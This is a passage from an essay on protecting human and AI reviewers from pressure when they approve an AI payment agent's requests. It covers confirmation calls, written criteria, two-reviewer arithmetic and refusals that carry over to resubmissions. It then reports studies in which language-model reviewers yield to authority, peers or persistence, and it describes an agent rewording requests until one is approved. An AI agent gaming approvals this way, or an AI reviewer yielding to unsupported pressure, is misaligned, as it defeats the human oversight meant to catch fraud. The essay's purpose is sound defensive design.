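Independent confirmation works against pressure that relies on a false identity. If the engineer phones the supplier and learns that the head of finance doesn't exist, the engineer can disregard the threat. A similar call could have stopped the Arup fraud.

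A call to confirm a request takes a few minutes, or a day if the right person is asleep or on leave. It can also seem like an accusation, which makes people reluctant to call a superior. A rule that covers everyone, including the chief executive, removes most of that awkwardness because the call no longer implies suspicion of anyone.

Confirming who made a request does not reduce the pressure when the request is genuine. If the engineer calls her manager to check that he really wants the change tonight, he will say yes.

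### Criteria written before the request arrives

If the manager is real, a rule made before his request gives the engineer better protection. The retailer might decide in January that nobody may weaken the check on new accounts until someone has tested the change against last year's fraud cases and recorded who asked for it. If the manager asks her to weaken the check in June, she can point out that nobody has done either. She is then applying the company's rule, and the manager has to challenge that rule or supply the evidence. Scott Shambaugh had similar protection when he turned down the AI agent's code.

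Written criteria also decide who has the burden of proof. With a rule against launching below the coldest temperature already tested, Thiokol's engineers would not have had to prove that Challenger's boosters would fail.

In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, a trial of training, 71 practising anaesthesiologists described what had kept them from challenging a colleague in a simulated operation. The five hurdles they mentioned most included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. Criteria can reduce the uncertainty but not the repercussions.

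Whoever writes the criteria will miss some cases. Vague criteria, such as "adequate testing", leave people as much to argue about as before, while strict ones block harmless changes. People can also waive the criteria, as NASA did when it waived a formal launch constraint for six flights in a row. The retailer should name the person who can grant exceptions and record each one under that person's name. Changes to the criteria shouldn't apply to requests that are already waiting, or people will press for a new rule instead of an approval.

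### A private judgement before discussion

The overseer can protect herself from group pressure by writing down her answer and a one-sentence reason before she hears what anyone else thinks. This worked well in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and it takes about a minute.

A written answer could also make her stubborn when she is wrong. She should be free to change it as long as she records the new evidence that changed her mind. She could write "the fraud team sent me their test results," for example, but not "everyone else seems fine with it."

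The rule should let overseers talk to one another, but only after they have finished writing. Faas and colleagues found that overseers value this contact, and a colleague may know something useful.

### The arithmetic of a second overseer

Many organisations require two people to approve anything important. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose each overseer wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*. Score a wrong approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The chance that both approve is the average of the two scores multiplied together. That equals the product of their averages, *p*², plus their covariance, which is *r* times the variance *p*(1 − *p*). So both approve with probability

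*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two overseers must both approve a request, and each alone would let through 30% of harmful ones (*p* = 0.3). Together they let through 9% if their errors are unrelated, 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 30% if it is 1, in which case the second overseer adds no protection.

Two overseers who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because the same pressure reaches both. Suppose half of all harmful requests come with pressure, and each overseer wrongly approves 50% of those and 10% of the rest, or 30% overall. If their errors were independent, both would approve 9% of harmful requests. Because pressure affects both, they approve 13%, even if they decide separately. For requests that come with pressure, the rate is 25%, and this is the rate that applies to someone who creates pressure on purpose.

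A second overseer also wrongly refuses some harmless requests that the first would have approved. The table uses the earlier threshold example, with 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The penalty is 19 points for each harmful approval and 1 for each mistaken refusal. Both overseers must approve, and pressure raises each one's threshold from 1 to 2. The totals use unrounded figures.

| Overseers | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Total cost |
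|---|---|---|---|
| One, no pressure | 7.9 | 151 | 301 |
| Two, no pressure, unrelated errors | 1.3 | 278 | 301 |
| One, under pressure | 25 | 22 | 497 |
| Two, under pressure, correlation 0.5 | 18.8 | 32 | 388 |
| Two, under pressure, unrelated errors | 12.5 | 43 | 280 |

Without pressure, the second overseer's mistaken refusals do exactly as much damage as the extra harm she catches, so the company gains nothing unless both overseers become a little more lenient. Under pressure, she is well worth having, even if she is only half as independent.

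These figures hold only if each overseer reads as carefully as she would alone. If each relies on the other to catch problems, and *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, then 25% of harmful requests get through even when the overseers' errors are unrelated.

### When joint decisions made people less honest

More basically, the formula assumes that working in a pair doesn't make either person more willing to approve. An experiment on bribery found that it can.

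Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a rule that anti-corruption bodies often recommend, that two people must agree. At the University of Munich, 192 participants played a game in which a briber could send money to an official. The official could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost outsiders 24. The same people played together for ten rounds.

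In some sessions, two officials had to decide jointly. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if that didn't settle it, the game counted their answer as a refusal.

A single official completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If the second official had only failed to check the first, the rate for pairs would have been at most 25%, so deciding together evidently made people more willing to take part.

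The officials' first private choices indicate that the increase in corruption with two officials came from what happened afterwards. When each official received the full bribe, both favoured the deal from the start in 24% of cases, and they disagreed in 32%. Either could have blocked the deal by holding out, but 73% of the disagreements ended in corruption, compared with 53% when they split the bribe. If the first choices had been final, and people had chosen the same way, only 24% of deals would have gone through, about as many as with one official. In the messages, only about 12% of statements mentioned the harm to outsiders, while most were about how to earn more from the briber.

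An approval procedure has to count each overseer's private judgement. If either overseer refuses at first, the request should fail unless somebody produces new evidence, which doesn't include a discussion between the two overseers.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found a similar effect without a briber. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, then did the same with another die. If the two reports matched, each person received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but these pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time. People who rolled both dice alone also lied, but less often, reporting matches 55% of the time.

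Money explained much of the difference. When the partner got one euro whatever happened, the average number of matches fell from 16.3 out of 20 to 8.3. Honest pairs would have had about 3.3, so taking away the partner's stake removed roughly 60% of the excess. The partners gained nothing from the remaining excess, so they may have lied to do the other person a favour, as a reviewer might for a colleague who is keen to launch.

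Neither experiment tested an overseer who had nothing to gain and whose job was to check. Schikora's officials were paid to say yes, and nobody asked the partners in Weisel and Shalvi's study to verify anything. The results apply best to two reviewers who share a launch bonus. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) found a milder effect in *Do two bribe less than one?*, where requiring two people on the briber's side to agree made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when people played repeatedly.

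A second overseer is most likely to help if she gains nothing from the approval, examines the change itself rather than the first overseer's summary, and answers before she learns what the first one decided. It also helps if the person who wants the approval doesn't choose her. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) give the example of a dishonest bank cashier who needs a colleague's approval to steal and so has to find a willing one. If one colleague in ten would approve the theft, a cashier who can choose will look for that colleague, while random assignment leaves a 10% chance of getting them.

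If the second overseer objects openly, she also gives the first an ally, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Having an ally made a large difference to Asch's participants.

### Refusals that carry over

If each attempt at a harmful request independently has a 5% chance of approval, a requester who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. An AI agent can reword and resubmit a request 20 times in an afternoon.

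Hospital staff were similarly vulnerable to repeated attempts in an experiment on *phishing*, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one fake phishing email a month. In the first month, 9.7% clicked on the link. After eight months, 56% had clicked at least once. If each email had an independent 10% chance of getting an employee to click, 57% would click at least once in eight months, although the real chances varied a lot from one email to another.

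The remedy is to make a refusal apply to the action, however it is requested. Any later request that would have the same effect goes back to the same overseer with her earlier reasons, and the requester has to state what has changed. Twenty attempts without new evidence then count as one, so the chance of approval stays at 5%.

Adding a second overseer would take much more work than carrying refusals over, and it could achieve the same result only if her errors were unrelated to the first overseer's. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a request, both would wrongly approve it 0.25% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 attempts would be about 5%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, that chance would rise to 41%.

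Barring repeat requests does make a mistaken refusal last longer. Allowing one appeal to a different reviewer would address this, but would raise a harmful request's chance of approval from 5% to nearly 10%. It is also hard to tell when two requests amount to the same action, particularly if a developer has split one change into five. The retailer could judge requests by what the system would be able to do afterwards, and treat any set of changes that lets money reach a new account without a check as the same request.

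Real attempts are rarely independent, so 64% is only a guide. An overseer who has refused something three times may become suspicious or get tired of refusing.

### Refusal as the default

If nobody approves a request before it expires, the action shouldn't happen. This default helps an overseer who dreads confrontation. An engineer who can't face telling her manager no may put off answering, and her delay keeps the payment system safe.

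The default protects her only while she stays silent. Schikora's pairs of officials had the same default, and the official who wanted the deal usually persuaded the other to agree.

Treating an unanswered request as a refusal can also do harm when inaction is dangerous. If an agent asks to disconnect a server that is leaking customers' card numbers, the leak continues until someone answers. The company should choose a default for each kind of action according to which outcome it can undo. It can reconnect a server, so the agent could disconnect one without an answer, but a payment should wait for approval because the company may never recover money sent to a thief.

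### A waiting period

A deadline puts much less pressure on an overseer who can't meet it. Suppose a change to payment checks can't go live until the next working day. Nobody at the retailer can then meet a demand to make the change tonight, so the supplier's threat to stop deliveries tomorrow gives the overseer no reason to decide now. She also has time to phone the supplier and run the fraud cases.

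A pause helps only if somebody uses it to examine the evidence. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers used theirs to overrule their engineers. The overseer's written judgement should therefore stand during the wait unless new evidence arrives. A longer wait also gives persistent people more time to write to her.

Every harmless change arrives a day late, which may matter little for a help page but a great deal for a security fix. The company will need an emergency route, and everyone in a hurry will want to use it. The company should therefore limit the route to reversible actions in types of emergency it listed beforehand, and someone should review each use the next morning.

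### A log of everyone who contacted the overseer

The overseer or her software can record who contacted her about a pending request, when, what they wanted and what evidence they gave. This record is most useful against hints. A manager who mentions the director's wishes in passing may hesitate if he knows that the head of risk will read his words next to the decision.

The log also makes campaigns easier to recognise. Three complaints spread over a fortnight can look unrelated, but listing them together may show that they share a phrase or come from accounts opened in the same week. An auditor could also use the log to look for signs of pressure.

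People will get around a log by talking to the overseer in the corridor, and she may not want to write down what her boss said. A colleague with a real warning might also keep quiet if the warning would go on record. The company should let people submit evidence in confidence, and someone outside the overseer's chain of command should keep the log. A second overseer should see the logged evidence straight away, but should see the names and number of people behind it only after she has written her own answer.

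### Phishing courses and timely warnings

Training costs less than hiring a second overseer and doesn't delay anything, so companies like it. The results are uneven.

Ho and colleagues randomly divided the hospital's staff into five groups. Four groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on a fake phishing link, while the fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. The wording of the email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on one about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about the vacation policy. Having recently taken the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

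One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter reached the end. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish a training page may be more careful to begin with.

A warning about one specific trick seems to work better. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), strangers asked university employees to hand over their keys. Of those who had been warned about such deceptions, 37.0% gave up their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. Signs of authority in the person asking had no significant effect, but a stranger probably had much less authority over these employees than the doctor on the telephone had over Hofling's nurses.

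The benefit of a warning may fade quickly. The same research group later phoned 48 university employees, told them their computers were sending spam and asked them to install a program. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues report in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* that 12 of the 26 employees who had received no warning complied, compared with one of the 11 who had received a leaflet and a reminder card a week earlier and six of the 11 who had received them two weeks earlier.

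These groups are too small to show how fast a warning wears off. The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, so the people left in the warned groups may have been more attentive. Still, if warnings fade within weeks, an annual course is a poor way to deliver them. A line on the approval screen, such as "Has anyone asked you to hurry? Call them back on a number you already had", would reach the overseer when she needs it.

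### Teaching clinicians to challenge a superior

Contradicting a boss is a different skill from recognising a fraud. Hospitals have tried to teach it, because junior staff sometimes stay silent when a senior doctor makes a mistake.

*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainee anaesthetists who learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than trainees who had received only general teamwork training.

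Three other randomised trials found no such benefit. In the trial of 71 practising anaesthesiologists, half took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulated operation and half took it afterwards, and the two groups challenged their colleagues about equally often. Oner, Fisher and Atallah (2018), in *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment*, trained maternity nurses in assertiveness and in repeating a concern when someone ignores it, but they scored no differently on speaking up than untrained nurses. *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* added a computer simulation to the training of respiratory therapy students, with no significant effect. Both groups also had classroom teaching and practice, so the trial didn't test whether those help.

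Trials of this size can miss a modest benefit. With about 35 people in each group and a yes-or-no outcome, researchers can reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 50% to 80%. The one success was with trainees, who may have had more to learn than experienced doctors.

The experienced anaesthesiologists' explanations suggest why a workshop wasn't enough. They said several things had helped them speak up, including a set form for raising a concern, certainty about the consequences, and a second opinion. A hospital or a retailer can provide all three through its procedures.

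Training might also be aimed at the wrong people. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises research of this kind for asking subordinates to be braver while neglecting what their leaders do. In that study, senior obstetricians made deliberate errors in front of teams who didn't know the errors were planned, then reflected on how their behaviour had encouraged or discouraged objections.

### Rehearsed pressure

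A company can test whether its approval procedures withstand pressure by planting a flawed change, having someone press the overseer to approve it, and observing what she does. The company must ensure that the change cannot take effect even if she approves it.

To measure the effect of pressure, the company also has to plant similar changes without it. If pressure cut refusals from 84% to 50%, as in the threshold example, about 27 staged requests of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Each member of a team of four would receive 13 or 14 staged requests, which would have to be spread over many months to keep reviewers from guessing which ones were staged.

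These tests deceive people at work, and a staged argument with a manager is more stressful than a fake email. The hospital described by Ho and colleagues had some safeguards. Employees knew that exercises took place, though not when, and were assured that the results would not affect their employment. But those who clicked and saw only an error message received no explanation. Bullée and colleagues handled this better, since their callers revealed the experiment at the end of the call and asked people why they had or hadn't complied.

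Overseers should agree to pressure tests when they take the job, and they should be told that a message was staged on the day they receive it. Staged messages shouldn't threaten anyone's job or invent a customer in despair, and nobody should imitate a real colleague without that person's consent. Managers should see results for the team, not for individuals.

That last promise creates a problem if one overseer approves every staged request, because the company then has good reason not to leave her alone with the payment system. The company could resolve this by telling overseers from the start that someone outside their management may see individual results and use them only to offer help or assign a second reviewer.

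An overseer who gets used to frequent tests may also decide that a strange request is only a drill and approve it to see what happens. The rules must require her to treat every request as real.

### The payment change again

Suppose the retailer had all of this in place when the agent asked to remove the one-day check. The engineer reads the request before her messages. The criteria require a test against past fraud cases and the name of whoever wanted the change, and the request includes neither. She writes "refuse: no fraud test, origin unknown". Then she reads the four messages and adds them to the log.

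| Message from | What she does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | Replies with the two missing items and the earliest possible date | He still wants the change, and he still appraises her |
| The teammate | Asks him and the others what they checked | She is still the one holding things up |
| The customer | Asks a colleague to send the refund by hand | The journalist may still write a story |
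| The supplier | Calls the number on file | Nothing, if the man is invented |

If the manager finds the missing evidence, a reviewer from the risk department looks at the code and the fraud results without seeing any of the messages. If he doesn't, the request expires. If the agent resubmits the request under another title, it goes back to the engineer with her refusal attached.

The supplier's message now has almost no influence, and the teammate's has little. The customer has her refund. The manager's pressure has weakened least, because he is a real person with real authority, and phone calls and waiting periods don't change what he can do to the engineer's career. Only protection from retaliation and a different reporting line would help with that.

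The manager will also direct some of his pressure at other people. If he can't get the engineer to approve the change, he can request an exception to the criteria or propose that payment changes no longer need a fraud test. Whoever decides on those requests is also an overseer and will need the same protection.

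## Whether AI reviewers resist pressure better than people

Even with good approval procedures, the manager could damage the engineer's career if she refused the payment change. He couldn't do that to an *AI reviewer*, a separate model that reads each of the payment agent's requests and recommends approving or refusing it.

1. An AI reviewer has no career, no friends and no fatigue.
2. It will therefore judge the request alone.
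3. It should therefore replace the human overseer, or at least back her up.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. A reviewer with nothing to lose is still open to informational influence. It may also have learned to give way, because developers train language models on human writing and then on human ratings that tend to reward agreement. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) interprets models' deference to experts as a learned habit, since they lose nothing by disagreeing. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that they respond to normative influence as well. Whichever interpretation is right, the retailer needs to know when a reviewer's answer changes.

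### Twelve AI auditors

Wang gave AI agents the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. In earlier experiments, human auditors had given way to their superiors. The study tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level. Five used OpenAI's GPT-6 models, three used Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, and four used two smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, each with reasoning on and off.

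Each agent reviewed an estimate in the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. In every case, management had recorded less than the audit team expected. For example, management had set aside $850,000 for bills that customers wouldn't pay, while the team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. After the agent gave its own estimate, Wang sent it one message saying that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low. The message asked the agent to reconsider but gave no reason or new document. The objector was the partner in charge, a fellow associate, an associate from another firm who was checking the audit's quality, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

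The table shows the average change in six of the settings, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the team's. Each cell lists the change after "too high" first, then the change after "too low". Negative numbers are moves towards the client's figure, and these moves are the closest equivalent to approving the payment change.

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
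|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

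The partner shifted the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings, and the fellow associate and the outside reviewer each did so in seven. But the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost entirely towards caution. If they reviewed payment changes the same way, a manager would struggle to talk them into approving one, but someone might persuade them to block an urgent security fix. The partner moved Sonnet 5.5 in both directions. Its average move towards the client would be worth about $220,000 in the case of the unpaid bills.

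The CFO had much less success. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 at every setting never moved towards his figure. Wang added the outside reviewer to test whether the agents were deferring to people inside their own firm, which could have explained the difference. The outsider moved the estimates at least as much as the fellow associate did, so Wang concludes that the agents' response depends on whether the objector has a stake in the outcome. The CFO was also the only objector who wasn't an auditor, so his lack of professional standing may explain part of the difference.

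Under either explanation, an AI reviewer is easier to sway when the pressure seems to come from a professional with no stake in the outcome. But an impostor would choose that role, and the engineer's manager may have an undisclosed bonus that depends on the launch.

In some messages, Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion or the CFO hint at a job with the client. Agents that received these hints moved 5.8 points less towards the objector's position, on average, than agents that received a trivial remark of the same length, and they referred the matter upwards much more often. The praise in both hints may explain part of the reduction, because an earlier remark that praised the work also made agents hold firmer. Opus 5.5 described the job offer as a threat to its independence in every trial, but never described the promotion that way.

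When an agent changed its estimate, it usually recalculated the figure from the accounts, and it mentioned the objector less than half the time. A person who read only the final explanation would often find no sign of pressure.

The study had no human participants, and each agent faced only one objection. Wang also cast the agents as associates, which gave them a superior. A company could leave its AI reviewer's rank out of the instructions, but nobody has shown that this would help the reviewer resist pressure.

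### Friends and fatigue

AI reviewers have no friendships to protect, but labeling peers as members of their own group can still make them more likely to conform. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven invented peers. Without labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the group's 13.3% of the time. This rose to 17.4% when the peers were labeled "AI assistants" like themselves. Models assigned to an arbitrary blue group followed a wrong blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong green one 4.2%. People showed the same pattern far more strongly in a 1990 experiment, following their own group 58% of the time and the other group 8%.

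Having the models reason before answering cut their conformity to 6.7% when there were no labels, and removed most of the labels' effect. Stronger models also conform to some extent. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the frontier models did, mainly when the group's answer was close to their own.

An AI reviewer's clearest advantage over people is probably that it is less subject to fatigue. It can review each request in a fresh conversation, so its thousandth review need not be worse than its first. The human testers in Anthropic's coding study caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But none of the pressure experiments measured this advantage, and someone who keeps pressing an AI reviewer can still succeed within one conversation.

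Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent 60 models scripted conversations in which a user pressed the same demand over four messages, such as agreeing that 5 × 9 is 54 or supporting a plan to quit work and day-trade. In the day-trading conversation, every model that gave in did so at the third or fourth message. Newer models gave in less overall, but all nine OpenAI models from 2026 gave in to a student who wanted encouragement to leave nursing school. Seven of those nine gave in on nothing else. Most models that gave in to the student only took back their warnings, which many people would consider kind, but a reviewer that withdrew a warning about fraud for the same reason would be failing at its job.

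### Telling yielding from updating

A reviewer that never changed its answer would pass every test of resistance to pressure, but it would also ignore a genuine fraud analysis from the manager. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test separately whether a model gives in to pressure and whether it responds to evidence. They first let the model answer alone. If the answer is right, they object without evidence, and if it is wrong, they supply evidence. The table adapts their method to approvals and adds two checks.

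| First answer | What the reviewer receives next | What a change of answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly refuses a harmful change | A demand to approve it, with no new facts | Yielding to pressure |
| Wrongly refuses a harmless change | Sound fraud-test results | Updating on evidence |
| Rightly refuses a harmful change | A neutral request to confirm | Drift |
| Rightly refuses a harmful change | The word "approve", attributed to nobody | Mere exposure to an answer |

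The last two rows matter because models sometimes change their answers without any social pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when they were only asked whether they were sure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) attributes most of the conformity in such tests to something other than a speaker's presence.

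The four small models that Ma and colleagues tested gave up between 17% and 74% of their correct answers in response to objections that came without evidence, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when they received evidence. Training them to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. After the training, one model gave in 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50 points.

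*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in 23 open-weight models. When several invented peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad knowledge test and 71% on a test of obscure facts. Five kinds of instruction, such as telling the model to reflect, made it reject peers whether they were right or wrong. In terms of the threshold example, such instructions move the reviewer's threshold without improving its sensitivity.

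Reasoning did better on subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer itself. On those subjects, a model using reasoning kept 7 percentage points more of its correct answers and accepted 10 points more of its peers' corrections. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) also found, across eight models, that whether a model yielded depended mainly on how hard the claim was to check. The retailer would therefore probably gain more by letting its AI reviewer run the fraud cases than by telling it to be firm.

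Most of Wang's agents used evidence, setting their first estimate significantly closer to the client's figure when three supporting documents accompanied management's explanation. But they had those documents before anyone objected, so the study doesn't show whether they would accept new evidence after an objection.

### Making the reviewer judge the request alone

The second step of the argument may work better as a design rule than as a prediction. The retailer could show the AI reviewer the code and test results but none of the messages.

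*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gives some support for this. Kim and Khashabi showed models the same counterargument either as a user's reply or beside the model's original answer for a neutral comparison. Seven of eight models accepted it more often when it came from the user. GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its correct answers in conversation and 13.4% in the comparison. These models are old, and the comparison didn't remove the problem, but it would be easy to test whether presenting counterarguments this way helps a current model.

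The request itself can still put pressure on an AI reviewer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) attributed wrong trivia answers to a verified source, and seven of eight models then abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. Most of the models gave way less when a user claimed expertise, so a test with insistent users would miss much of this weakness. Trusting a verified source is reasonable if somebody has verified it. The AI reviewer therefore needs independent confirmation, just as the engineer does, and should look up the source instead of trusting a label in the payment agent's summary.

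Having the reviewer record its answer before it sees anyone else's may also help, as it did for people in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. Ni (2026) tested one model in *Position Matters More Than Channel* and found that showing it its earlier correct reasoning prevented most of the effect of an unsupported wrong claim. But when the earlier reasoning was wrong, showing it to the model reduced the share of mistakes the model corrected from 80% to 23%. To avoid this, the retailer could have a fresh copy of the model assess any new evidence without seeing the first answer.

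### A person and an AI reviewer together

If an AI reviewer replaced the engineer entirely, everyone who wanted an approval would be trying to persuade the same model. Someone with access to that model could practice in private until a request got through, and the reviewer's log would include only the final attempt. The retailer can also send the AI reviewer thousands of staged requests without deceiving or distressing an employee. It should repeat this test whenever the model changes, although it can only test the pressures it thinks of.

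Using an AI reviewer to back up the engineer is more promising, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared their judgements of real and synthetic images offered as legal evidence. People's correct answers had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 with a model's, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly approve 30% of harmful requests and both must approve. By the formula for two overseers, about 15% of harmful requests would get past a person and a model whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and about 25% would get past two models with a correlation of 0.75. A reviewer from the same model family as the payment agent may add even less, because *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the two would share blind spots.

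Nobody pressed for a particular answer in the image study, however, and pressure could remove the advantage. Suppose that pressure raises the engineer's chance of approving a harmful request from 10% to 50%, and that the two reviewers' errors are otherwise unrelated. If the AI reviewer's chance stays at 10%, 5% of these requests will get past both. If it also rises to 50%, 25% will get past both, the same as with two people under pressure. The two could also give in to different kinds of pressure, the engineer to a manager's displeasure and the model to a false claim of verification.

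The human and AI reviewers must also not influence each other. Wang warns that if the AI reviewer defers to a person's unsupported opinion, the second check only repeats the first, and people conform to AI advisers as well. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that human forecasters who could see each other's forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training were not. People may not have joined the teams at random, so this is only an association, but it suggests that keeping the reviewers apart matters more than training them differently.

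Keeping the engineer and the AI reviewer apart means she loses its help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court cases that the defendant hadn't contested. People who saw an AI system's recommendations generally did better than either people or the system alone, and they caught most of the system's mistakes. The engineer could have the same help if she and the AI reviewer each recorded an answer before exchanging evidence, under the same rules as two human overseers.

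To find out whether the combined design resists pressure, researchers could have working engineers and AI reviewers separately judge the same harmful and harmless changes. Some requests, chosen at random, would come with pressure on the person, the model or both, in the form most likely to work on each. The main result would be the share of harmful changes that both approve. If that share stayed near 5% when both were under pressure, the second reviewer would be providing the intended protection. A few dozen harmful changes would be enough to tell 5% from 25%. The researchers would also need to count the harmless changes that either reviewer refused, and check that real evidence still changed both reviewers' decisions.
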